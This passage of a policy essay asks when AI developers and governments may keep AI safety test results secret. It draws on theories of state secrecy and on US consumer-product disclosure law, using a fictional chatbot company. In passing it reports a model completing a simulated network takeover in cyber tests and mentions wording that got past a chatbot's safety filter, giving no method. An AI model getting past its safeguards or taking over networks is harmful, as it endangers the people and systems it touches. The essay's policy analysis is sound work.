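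UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary access, as its American counterpart does. It has nevertheless published results on named models. In April 2026 it reported its cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute described the kind of task but did not publish instructions for carrying it out. A similar report on Brindle's model would give readers the 71 per cent score, the type of questions and an independent judgement of what the score means.

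The institute has sometimes withheld the names of the models it tested, as in May 2024, when it published results for five language models identified only by colour. Voters and legislators can learn from such reports what the technology can do in general, and leaving out the names makes it harder for an attacker to pick the most useful product. But the reports don't help someone decide which chatbot to use, and journalists can't tell which company to question about a particular score.

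The institute's findings also reach the public through companies. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, the American centre. CAISI may have found weaknesses and reported them in confidence, and the companies choose what to include in their cards. The *Claude Mythos Preview* results are stronger public evidence because the institute published them itself.

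The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office legal powers that the British and American institutes lack, including the power to demand information and evaluate models itself. The Commission could begin to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. The reports that companies send the office under the code of practice can reach level 4, but the act does not require the office to publish its own test results.

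The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models it considers a systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. People could use the list to see which models face the strictest rules, but not whether anyone had tested a particular model or what the test found. In the United States, a classified process determines which models are "covered", the equivalent category, and the government has published no list.

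## When can a democracy accept secrets it cannot inspect?

A police force can announce that it uses unmarked cars without publishing their number plates. Voters can then vote against politicians who support the practice, while the details that make it work stay secret. State secrecy is easiest to defend when it covers only such details. The White House's refusal to publish its framework for testing AI models is harder to defend, because the framework is closer to a policy than to an operational detail.

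### The publicity principle

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's classic defence of open government is *An Essay on Political Tactics* (1791). He was writing about parliaments, but his reasons apply more widely. Members who know that the public is watching have a motive to do their duty, voters can judge candidates on evidence, and an assembly can learn from people outside it. Bentham called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy", yet he would suspend publicity when it would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people or punish guilty ones too harshly. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, a study of one of his plans for residential institutions, adds that he valued secrecy that protects critics of government from retribution. The first exception would cover the wording that got past the filter of Brindle, the fictional chatbot company, but a test result that merely embarrassed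 Brindle would probably not qualify for any of them.

Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter test in his essay on perpetual peace (1795). Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it (its "maxim") could not survive publication. For example, a state might promise to help an ally but privately reserve the right to break its word whenever its own survival is at stake. If it announced that reservation, nobody would ally with it. Kant concluded that the policy is wrong because it works only if it is concealed.

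The test still permits some secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it applies to the maxim, not the act, so someone may act in secret if they could openly defend the principle they are following. Brindle could publish the rule "we withhold ways round our filter until we have fixed them" on its website without defeating the rule's purpose, but not "we withhold results that would lose us customers".

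Passing the test proves little, however. Kant admitted that a power strong enough to ignore opposition can announce unjust plans openly, and a company with no serious competitors could perhaps do the same. Officials who apply the test in private may also judge their own policies leniently. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the encyclopedia, thought the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity was to make actual publicity more likely.

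### Thompson's paradox

Kant's test seems too harsh on surprise inspections, which would be useless if inspectors announced each visit. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) examines policies like these, which citizens may well want but which work only in secret. Citizens can't approve a particular secret without seeing it, and once they have seen it, the policy no longer works. This creates a conflict within democracy, because holding officials to account requires publicity, but some policies that voters want require secrecy.

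Thompson's solution is that citizens can openly decide which kinds of things officials may keep secret, even though they cannot see each one, and can review the secrets later. The legal scholar Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, describes this as a sequence. At Time One the public decides how much transparency to give up, at Time Two officials act out of sight, and at Time Three the public may judge what they did.

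California's SB 53 follows the first part of this sequence. The legislature decided in public the grounds on which AI developers may redact their safety documents, but the law doesn't require developers to publish the full text later, so Time Three may never happen.

Amy Gutmann and Thompson had already set similar conditions in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Officials may hide a policy's details, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified and to review the details after officials have carried it out. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar 2007) illustrates this with secret prisons. The government would need public approval to have such prisons, but would not have to discuss any particular one.

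### Shallow and deep secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow from deep secrets in 1988. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what anyone said there, the discussion is a shallow secret. If she doesn't know the meeting took place, it is a deep secret.

Pozen treats the depth of a government secret as a matter of degree. A secret becomes shallower as more people know that it exists, as those people become more varied, as they know more about it, and as they learn of it sooner. In his example, the CIA is secretly planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If Justice Department lawyers hear of the plan, the secret becomes shallower even though the public suspects nothing, because the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law and they may try to stop the assassination.

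A blacked-out virus name in a system card is a shallow secret, because readers can see that something is missing. A bad result that a company leaves out of its summary is a deep secret for readers, even if a government institute has seen it. Officials can make a secret shallower without revealing its content. When the White House cyber office withheld its testing records from the campaign group Protect Democracy, it listed them, so the public at least knows that messages to AI companies about trusted partners exist.

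Outsiders can't request or challenge a secret they don't know exists. Protect Democracy could request the testing framework because an executive order had announced it. Judges can't help until someone sues. Pozen therefore expects little from freedom of information laws or courts for deep secrets. He prefers rules that force officials to disclose the types of action they take, their reasons and their legal authority, but not the specific content. Sweden, for example, keeps an official register of government documents, so people can see that a document exists even if they can't read it.

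Deep secrets also undermine Thompson's solution. Pozen doubts that citizens can rationally consent to future actions of which they will not have "the faintest understanding", and compares a vote to allow deep secrets to a vote to give up the right to vote. He admits that deep secrecy can sometimes do good. Health officials who discover a new virus might say nothing until they know how dangerous it is, and so avoid a panic over something harmless. But their expertise in disease gives them no special competence to decide whether preventing panic matters more than letting people take precautions. AI testers who discover a dangerous ability are in much the same position.

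The legal scholar Condon argues that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. Readers who see a black bar know that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it is the name of a virus or evidence that a company broke the law, so someone else has to check the redacted text.

### Who would notice an abuse?

Sagar doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Officials who hold a secret are usually the only people who can judge how much harm its release would do, so asking them to justify the secrecy is, he writes, "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Even giving reasons can reveal too much, so governments sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a secret exists. If citizens insist on reasons, they may get only very general ones.

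Sagar gives the example of the American intelligence budget, whose total officials refused for decades to publish. The former CIA director William Colby argued that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included, which would soon lead to details of the agency's work. The example has since become weaker. In 2007 Congress ordered officials to publish the total each year, and they have continued to do so, which suggests that the figure was less sensitive than they had claimed. However, this evidence emerged only after half a century, and only because Congress required disclosure.

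Legislators and judges can examine secrets on the public's behalf, but the executive runs the security agencies and can limit what these overseers see. Sagar concludes that democracies rely in practice on leaks. He finds this troubling because discovering an abuse then depends on private institutions, such as newspapers, and on the personal virtues of leakers. Pozen adds that leaks tend to be late and incomplete. The CIA's secret prisons came to light in late 2005, perhaps four years after the agency set them up.

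Leaks have already provided much of this information about AI, including the reported contents of the White House framework and OpenAI employees' complaints about hurried tests of GPT-4o. Sagar (2013), replying to another article by Pozen, argues that legal, technological and political constraints have kept the executive from stopping leaks, so they will probably continue. But they are a haphazard way to learn about a product that more than a billion people use.

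Sagar's objection applies less strongly to AI companies' test scores than to spying. The CIA may be the only body that can tell whether a detail would expose one of its agents, but many biologists outside Brindle can judge whether publishing "71 per cent" would help someone make a weapon. Outside experts made similar judgments when they vetted McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard. The objection is much stronger when the finding rests on classified knowledge of weapons.

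### Secret facts and secret law

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller made publication a basic requirement of law, but he accepted that a legislature might have to hide the details of an act funding research into a new weapon. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* notes that he saw such secrecy as a "grim necessity" for extreme circumstances, and argues that this view is hopelessly out of date because governments now resort to secrecy so often.

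In Fuller's case, citizens lose a fact about how the government spent their money. They lose more when a government hides a rule about what its officials may do, because they then have no standard for judging the facts that do emerge. Someone who discovers that an agency has read her emails can't tell whether it broke the rules if the rules are secret. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) reports that secret rules, directives and legal interpretations have governed American surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings.

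Christopher Kutz, another legal philosopher, objects to secret law even when it harms nobody in particular. He argues that citizens learn from the law what their state stands for and what it does in their name, so people who live under hidden laws do not know what kind of political community they belong to. This objection is more abstract than Fuller's and may not persuade everyone. Pozen argues for publishing legal interpretations on more practical grounds, because what a president believes he may do is often a good guide to what he will do.

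The White House framework contains secret rules for how officials obtain and handle unreleased models, and the legal basis the government claims for it is also secret. Calling it "secret law" would still be too strong, since companies can decline to take part. A list of trusted partners is a secret fact, but the rules for choosing them are closer to secret law and much less useful to an attacker.

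### When the government uses AI in secret

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) examines secrecy about the government's own use of AI in national security. The first "black box" is the ordinary secrecy of security agencies, and the second is the AI system, whose workings are hard to understand. For example, an agency might use a model to choose people for surveillance without the public knowing that the model exists, and the official who approves each name may not be able to explain why the model picked it. A member of Congress with clearance could learn about the program and still not understand the model's choices. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, notes that security agencies are racing to bring such systems into their work, most of which they do in classified settings.

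Anyone can use a consumer chatbot, so researchers and journalists can test it themselves, although they can't reach the version without safeguards. The findings that companies withhold are also fairly easy to understand. Readers don't need to know how a neural network works to understand the significance of Brindle's finding that novices did far better in the laboratory with its model than without it. Publication would therefore solve most of the problem with Brindle's secrecy, which makes it easier to remedy than the secrecy Deeks describes. But unlike Brindle's managers, the officials in her book answer, at least formally, to an elected president. The two problems overlap when an intelligence agency uses a classified benchmark to assess a consumer model.

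### Four questions to ask about a secret

These arguments lead to four questions that a citizen can ask without seeing the secret. Is the rule that permits the secrecy public, as Thompson requires? Do outsiders know that something is being withheld? Does anyone other than its keeper review the secret? When does the secrecy end? The table applies these questions to a method, a verdict and a rulebook.

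| | Wording that defeated Brindle's filter | Finding, a month after release, that Brindle's model crossed its danger threshold | White House testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule public? | Yes, if a law or published policy covers such details | No rule permits the silence; SB 53 just doesn't expressly require publication yet | No, because the rules are what officials are hiding |
| Do outsiders know of the secret? | Yes, if the system card mentions the attacks | No | Yes |
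| Who reviews it? | The outside firm that found it, perhaps a government institute | Possibly nobody | A judge, if the lawsuit gets that far |
| When does it end? | When Brindle fixes the flaw | Perhaps when Brindle releases its next model | No public date |

Keeping the method secret can pass all four questions if Brindle mentions the attacks and an outsider has seen the wording, but keeping the verdict secret fails nearly all of them. From 2028 an auditor under the Illinois law might come across the verdict, but the product could be long gone by then.

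A verdict about an unrepaired safeguard is a harder case because Brindle would reveal a bad result by admitting that it was withholding one, which is a small version of Sagar's problem. Thompson's advance rule offers a solution. Before running any tests, Brindle could promise to publish every result about its safeguards within 60 days, or sooner if it has repaired the fault. Everyone would then know that results might be waiting, and nobody could infer from the delay that a particular result was bad. The promise works only if Brindle holds good results for the same time and someone outside Brindle checks that it keeps its word.

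The framework's failure affects other secrets because the framework governs them, including the reviews of individual models. As long as it is hidden, citizens can't tell which rule allows officials to withhold those reviews, or whether officials have followed it. A defender could reply that the framework does rest on a public rule, since the general rules on classification are public, but those rules don't show citizens what the framework allows. A judge who read the framework in private could decide whether the exemptions in the freedom of information law apply, but could not give voters the chance to reject the framework's terms.

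Pozen would be more tolerant of secrecy in a crisis, when officials have clear legal authority and narrow, uncontroversial aims, disclosure would be very harmful, and officials admit what they did as soon as they can. A company that has just discovered a flaw in software used by hospitals could meet most of these conditions for a few weeks.

Time limits on secrecy also need to be much shorter for AI products than for military secrets. American officials who classify a document normally set a date for its release, which may be ten or more years away. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT about nine months after adding it. A finding released after ten years, or even after 12 months, would come too late to help the people who used the product.

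### Do elected leaders already have this authority?

Many officials might object that voters chose a president to protect the country, and that this job includes keeping secrets. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) develops a careful version of this argument. It accepts that people have a right to government information, but argues that a general right cannot settle which documents it covers. People disagree about what they need to know, so a legislature has to draw the line, which also creates an area of legitimate secrecy. In a 2013 case, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Serbia's intelligence agency for refusing to hand over information, relying on the fact that the agency had defied an order from Serbia's own information commissioner.

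*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* applies to this question the philosophical idea that authority is content-independent. People who accept a government's right to rule accept its decisions because of who made them and how, without having to approve of each one. Just as a citizen pays a tax she voted against, she may, on this view, have to accept a decision she is not allowed to see.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that all state secrecy is undemocratic. It does not let a president withhold information at will, because the legislature decides what may be kept secret. In the United States, Congress did so in the Freedom of Information Act, so the White House can rely on the argument only if the exemptions it claimed cover the framework. The argument fits less well with deep secrets, whose existence the public does not know about. Voters can remove a government over taxes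 they dislike, but not over a secret they have never heard of, and its rivals can't raise that secret in an election if they haven't heard of it either.

Officials who have a legitimate right to keep secrets can still misuse it. According to the Blog of the APA (2026), published by the American Philosophical Association, Polish leaders believed security required them to help the United States with its secret programme of extraordinary rendition, the transfer of terrorism suspects outside normal legal process. They saw the American alliance as protection against Russia. Even if the leaders were right about the alliance, Polish voters had no chance to say whether it justified helping with rendition.

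AI companies cannot rely on the argument from elections, because nobody elects them. Brindle's power to withhold findings comes from trade secret law, contracts and gaps in the statutes, all of which legislators can change. California's legislators chose the grounds for redaction deliberately and in public, but it is much less clear that they meant to let a company leave out a result like Brindle's novice trial.

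## How does consumer law handle risk findings about other products?

Legislators long ago set rules for what the makers of cars, drugs, pesticides and household goods must reveal about the dangers of their products, and those rules differ widely. An American can look up a car's crash-test rating before buying it and can ask the government for a weedkiller's toxicity studies. But if a company tells officials that its treadmill has injured children, federal law normally forbids the officials to publish that report until the company agrees to a recall.

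### A duty to report and a duty to keep quiet

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees thousands of kinds of household goods. Section 15(b) of the act requires companies to report hazards to the agency, and Section 6(b) limits what the agency may then tell the public.

Under section 15(b), a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must inform CPSC "immediately" if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The agency's guidance to businesses defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days, but the agency advises companies to report when in doubt. The duty applies even if the product has not yet hurt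 anyone.

The report then stays confidential under Section 6(b), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*. Officials may release it only if the agency has filed a complaint about the product, accepted a settlement such as a recall plan, received the company's consent, or published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure at short notice.

For other information that would identify a company, such as accident reports from consumers, the agency must follow a procedure:

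1. It sends the company a summary and normally waits 15 days for comments.
2. It takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair.
3. If the company says a document is inaccurate and the agency decides to publish it anyway, it gives at least five more days' notice.
4. The company may ask a federal court to block the release, and the court can do so if the agency skipped its checks.
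5. If the agency publishes, it must include the company's comments on request.

The agency can shorten the waiting periods in an emergency, and it cannot use these rules to withhold information from congressional committees. According to CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the restrictions also cover releases under the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist who requests accident data by brand has to wait too.

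Supporters of section 6(b) argue that a false alarm can ruin a good product and that companies report more readily when their reports stay confidential. The law firm Mintz (2020) adds that the CPSC has the final say on publication and that companies very rarely sue. The campaign group Public Citizen objects in *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) that the process is laborious and delays information that consumers need. Even so, section 6(b) leaves officials freer to publish than the outside evaluators who need OpenAI's written approval, because the CPSC can overrule a company's objections.

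### The Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play sleeper in October 2009. It held a baby at a 30-degree angle, although paediatricians advised that babies sleep flat on their backs. The House Oversight Committee's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, reconstructs what the company and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) knew. The later figures in the table come from CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023).

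| Date | What insiders knew or did | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fisher-Price hears that a 15-week-old died in the sleeper | Nothing |
| February 2018 | Fisher-Price reports 14 deaths to the agency, whose staff count 17 | Nothing |
| 31 May 2018 | The agency is still investigating | Babies have died in "inclined sleep products"; no brand named |
| 1 April 2019 | Consumer Reports asks the agency about 29 deaths | Nothing yet |
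| 5 April 2019 | Fisher-Price has proposed a limited recall | The agency names the Rock 'n Play and reports 10 deaths since 2015 |
| 12 April 2019 | Fisher-Price agrees to a full recall | More than 30 reported deaths |
| January 2023 | The agency and Fisher-Price repeat the recall | About 100 reported deaths, at least 8 of them after the recall |

Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, had the figures because agency staff had mistakenly sent it accident data without removing the names of manufacturers and products. CPSC's *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure* confirms that the agency discovered the unauthorised release on 1 April 2019. The agency asked the magazine to destroy the data, and the magazine refused. The committee's staff found no sign that the agency or Fisher-Price had been planning a recall before then.

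The staff's claim that section 6(b) caused much of the delay is only partly convincing. The law allowed the agency to publish an urgent health finding in 2018, and when the agency finally acted, it gave Fisher-Price just 24 hours' notice. The agency was also unsure that the sleeper had caused the deaths. Fisher-Price's consultants claimed that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. Officials rejected the comparison because it undercounted second-hand cribs, but they had no better study until they paid $248,000 for one. Section 6(b) does give a cautious agency reasons to wait, because it demands accuracy and lets companies sue. But parents could have used an uncertain warning in the meantime, since putting a baby in a flat crib is easy.

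Fisher-Price says it could not confirm the circumstances of some of the reported deaths, or even that the product was a Rock 'n Play. A baby's death in a sleeper also doesn't prove that the sleeper caused it, just as Brindle's score of 71 per cent means little without a human baseline.

### The Peloton Tread+

Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people, pets and objects under its rear end, but it did not tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) until March 2021. By then it had more than 150 reports, including reports of a child's death and 13 injuries, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement With Peloton* (2023), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the agency alleged Peloton had moved a warning label to the rear of the machine and considered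 a design change years before it reported the hazard.

On 17 April 2021 the agency warned people with children to stop using the machine, citing 39 incidents. It issued the warning without Peloton's agreement, but section 6(b) required it to include the company's reply, in which Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the machine was safe. Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills 18 days later. CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021), which preserves the earlier warning, lists 72 reports of people or objects being pulled under and 29 injuries to children. These totals differ from those in the later settlement, apparently because the agency counted different sets of reports.

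Some of the news was public before the warning. Peloton had announced the child's death in March, and Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021) notes that the *Washington Post*, citing an unnamed official, reported the dispute hours before the agency's press release. As with the Rock 'n Play, the public learned something because information came out outside the official procedure.

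Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act required Peloton to report promptly, and section 6(b) protected the confidentiality of its report, but the company still reported late. Its $19,065,000 penalty suggests that confidential reporting needs enforcement. AI developers who voluntarily share findings with government institutes face no such penalty for withholding one.

### Complaints the public can read, and attempts at reform

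The agency's website SaferProducts.gov avoids part of the problem. Congress ordered the database in 2008, and it opened in 2011. Consumers, doctors and others can use it to report a harm or a risk of harm. The U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database* requires them to give their contact details and verify that the report is true to the best of their knowledge. The agency sends the report to the manufacturer, which can comment or dispute it, and normally publishes it about ten working days later. Section 6(b) doesn't apply to these consumer reports but still covers what companies submit, so the public can read a parent's account of an accident but not the manufacturer's analysis of the same defect.

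One company sued to keep a report out of the database, and a federal judge let the case proceed under seal, with the company anonymous. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that this secrecy violated the public's right of access to the courts.

Some members of Congress want to repeal section 6(b) through a bill called the Sunshine in Product Safety Act, which has not become law. Consumer Reports' *Letter to House Oversight Committee on Fisher-Price* (2021) lists repeal first among its proposed reforms. The agency proposed revising its disclosure rules in 2023, but it cannot change the statute.

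The agency has been warning the public more often under the existing law. Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations* (2026) reports that Brien Lorenze, then the agency's executive director, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that unilateral warnings, issued without a company's cooperation, had risen by 159 per cent. Many of these warnings may concern overseas sellers who never answer the agency's letters, so the increase doesn't prove that the agency has become bolder with large American firms. It does suggest that officials can do a good deal under section 6(b) if they choose to.

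Their decision depends on who runs the agency. President Trump removed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and the agency had a single commissioner from August 2025. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced the return of a quorum in September. The agency's 2026 budget request would pay for 459 employees, compared with about 545 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*.

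### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no equivalent of section 6(b). It buys new cars from dealers, crash-tests them and publishes star ratings, which carmakers must print on the window sticker. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days, and the agency publishes the notice. The House Oversight Committee's report quotes David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, as saying that the agency was able to call for the recall of millions of dangerous Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew.

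Publishing a crash test's method lets carmakers prepare for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, introduced a test that struck the front corner on the driver's side. Some manufacturers then strengthened only that side. When the institute tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver-side ratings, only one did equally well. The institute then added a passenger-side test and kept publishing the results. AI testers who worry that models will memorise their questions could similarly add new tests and keep publishing the results.

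Car safety law keeps more information confidential when it comes from the companies. After a series of fatal rollovers involving Firestone tyres, Congress required manufacturers in 2000 to send NHTSA regular early-warning data. The agency publishes the claims about deaths, injuries and property damage. It keeps the data on warranty claims, field reports and complaints to the manufacturer confidential, because competitors could use them to learn about a product's quality. These data often contain the earliest signs of trouble, so the public can see claims about past harm but lacks much of the information that might help predict future harm.

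Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes that occur while automated driving or driver-assistance systems are in use. The agency publishes each report, but a company may claim confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for. Tesla has done this widely, so its entries often show that a crash happened and how severe the injuries were, but not what the system did. The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing details in 2024. In May 2025, with the case still undecided, Tesla asked the judge to keep them secret, arguing that disclosure would help its competitors.

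### Drugs, pesticides and chemicals

Drug companies used to withhold the results of many trials that went badly. Since 2007, American law has required them to register most trials beyond the earliest phase on a public site, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must normally post the results within a year of the trial's main completion date, but they can delay this for products still awaiting approval.

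Companies register clinical trials before anyone knows the outcome, so they cannot register only their successes, and outsiders can see when a result is missing. In 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used the register to check 4,209 trials with overdue or posted results. They reported in *The Lancet* that 41 per cent had met the deadline and 64 per cent had reported at all. Nobody could do a similar count for AI tests, because no register of them exists. Such a register would also have shown how many Llama 4 versions Meta tried on Chatbot Arena before publishing the best score.

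The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, generally denies trade-secret protection to health and safety studies of chemicals on the market. A company may still hide details that would reveal its manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. Since 2016, the act has limited most other confidentiality claims to ten years unless the company renews them. Disclosing the safety evidence while protecting the manufacturing details is roughly like disclosing the score on Brindle's biology test while protecting the method.

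Pesticide law takes a similar approach and produced the leading court case. Congress changed the law in 1978 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish the health, safety and environmental data that companies had to submit to sell pesticides. Monsanto, which said it had spent more than $23 million on such data, argued that this took its property without compensation.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property. The law had promised confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking that required compensation. A company that submitted data after the law changed in 1978 had no such claim, because it had knowingly accepted the new terms in return for permission to sell. The Court also thought that disclosure let the public check the agency's decisions and judge risks specific to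 their own use of a product. To protect competition, Congress required anyone requesting the data to affirm that they would not pass it to a multinational pesticide producer.

The ruling suggests that a legislature could require AI developers to publish future test results without compensating them, provided it announced the rule in advance. The Supreme Court complicated this in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a raisin reserve, by explaining that permission to sell a hazardous pesticide is a special government benefit, while the ordinary right to sell raisins is not. Chatbots are like raisins in that nobody needs a licence to release one in the United States, but their possible use in making weapons makes them more like pesticides. A danger to health doesn't by itself remove the need for compensation, since a federal appeals court held in 2002 that Massachusetts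 could not force tobacco companies to hand over ingredient lists for possible publication without compensating them. That decision may not extend to test scores, though, because they are not recipes as ingredient lists are.

### Chemical plants and the reading rooms

Chemical plant operators need to worry that a safety study will help a terrorist, which the makers of pesticides and cars seldom do. In 1984 a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded to this and other accidents in 1990 by requiring American plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to file risk management plans, which were due in June 1999.

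Each plan had to describe a worst-case accident. For a toxic gas, the plant assumed that its largest single tank emptied within ten minutes in weather that disperses gas slowly. It then calculated how far the gas would travel at a dangerous concentration and how many people lived within that distance. The plant could count passive protections, such as an enclosure, but not active ones, such as an alarm or a shut-off valve, because those might fail. It could include active protections in a separate, more likely scenario. Similarly, Bowen and colleagues propose publishing results for AI from before and after a developer adds safeguards.

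The EPA planned to put the plans online. Security officials, including the FBI, and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database would show terrorists which plants could kill the most people. In August 1999 Congress exempted the worst-case scenarios from the Freedom of Information Act while the government studied the dangers and benefits of publication. The rules that followed in 2000 gave different readers different access:

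- Anyone can visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms, with at least one in every state, after showing photo identification. Visitors can read the scenarios on paper and take notes, but they can't copy them.
- A visitor can see the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country each month, and for all plants in the area where they live or work.
- Anyone can ask the EPA whether an address might lie within a plant's danger zone, without learning the details.
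- Officials and emergency planners can use the full data for their work, but face penalties for releasing it in forbidden forms.
- Companies can publish their own scenarios, and the 1999 law made most of the plants hold a public meeting to explain the local risks.

This arrangement works fairly well for a plant's neighbours if they live near a reading room and have time to visit. It works badly for researchers, because about 15,000 plants filed plans, and at ten a month one person would need 125 years to read them all. Congress accepted this limitation deliberately, because an attacker could use the same access as a journalist to compare plants across the country.

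In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that 123 plants each had a worst-case scenario that could threaten more than a million people. Voters could learn the scale of the danger without attackers getting a list of the plants. But the EPA had become more secretive after the attacks of 11 September 2001, taking even the less sensitive parts of the plans off its website.

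A plant's worst-case result is more sensitive than most AI scores, because a terrorist would want to know how many people are in range, while a score of 71 per cent gives only a slight hint about which chatbot to choose. If the public may read the plant results under supervision, it is hard to see why an AI company's scores need stricter treatment. Reading rooms look better suited to AI test methods, such as the prompts Brindle used and a redacted sample of its questions. The limit of ten plants would have no effect if applied to chatbots, since there are only a handful of leading ones. The extra access for local people has no equivalent for chatbots, because a pathogen made with a chatbot's help could harm people anywhere.

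### The duty to warn

Courts can also make a company disclose a danger through product liability law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American law, a product is defective if the seller left out reasonable warnings or instructions that could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A seller can also have a duty to warn after the sale if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people at risk and assume they are unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be grave enough to justify the burden of warning them.

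An AI company would find part of the post-sale test unusually easy to meet because it can contact its users directly. Brindle can put a message on every user's screen, whereas a toaster maker may not know who owns its toasters. Courts have not settled how far the law applies to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims, including failure to warn, against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product with respect to its design. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

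Bystanders can sue too. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car swerved into oncoming traffic, apparently because of a defect, and hit another vehicle. The California Supreme Court held that the people in the other vehicle could sue the manufacturer. It said bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who at least have a chance to inspect the product. Injured bystanders can therefore be compensated, but they are seldom warned beforehand, because the manufacturer normally warns the user and relies on the user's care to protect everyone else.

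### What would carry over to AI

The table applies each rule to Brindle's laboratory trial with novices. The example again has the company running the trial a month after release, when California's SB 53 does not expressly require publication.

| Rule for other products | What would happen to Brindle's result |
|---|---|
| Household goods | Brindle tells the agency within 24 hours, or after a short investigation; the public hears only after a recall plan, a complaint, an urgent finding or Brindle's consent |
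| Driver-assistance crashes | Nothing until someone comes to harm; then a public entry, perhaps without the description |
| Drug trials | The trial appears in a public register soon after the first novice joins, and the scores normally follow within a year |
| Pesticides | The public can get the study, apart from manufacturing secrets |
| Chemical plants | Anyone can read the result in a supervised room and take notes |
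| Duty to warn | Users may get a warning, probably without the numbers |

Section 15(b)'s trigger suits AI best because it depends on what a company knows and can apply before anyone is injured, though the existing act probably does not cover software sold without a physical product. Early registration would also transfer easily, since a register entry needs only the fact and broad subject of a test. Section 6(b) is useful too because it sets deadlines for objections and attaches the company's reply to the warning, which answers the complaint that a bare score misleads people.

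Recalls would work better for AI products that run on a company's own computers than for physical goods. In the 13 months to March 2023, the safety agency asked websites to remove 3,981 listings for recalled second-hand Rock 'n Play sleepers, as its chairman complained in *Chair Hoehn-Saric Letter to Mattel CEO Ynon Kreiz* (Hoehn-Saric, 2023). Brindle could withdraw its chatbot everywhere in minutes, and no old copies would stay in use unless people had downloaded the model.

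Product safety agencies also rely on injury counts, which AI regulators can hardly collect. The CPSC gathers injury data from about 100 hospital emergency departments, where trained staff record the product involved, according to Mondaq's *Democratic Lawmakers Urge CPSC To Halt NEISS Modernization Efforts* (2026). A nurse can write down "treadmill" but may never learn that a patient followed a chatbot's advice. For the gravest dangers, such as an engineered outbreak, there may be no injuries to count until a disaster has happened. Officials became alarmed about the Rock 'n Play infant sleeper when their records showed 15 deaths, which they raised to 17 the same day. An AI regulator would have to act on test results alone, so hiding those results removes a larger share of the evidence than it would for a sleeper.

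A general-purpose product is also harder to judge. An infant sleeper has one use, and investigators could ask whether its angle made that use dangerous. A chatbot gives recipes, legal advice and help with laboratory work, and an update can change how it does all of them overnight, so a single crash rating or finding of "defective" would soon be out of date.

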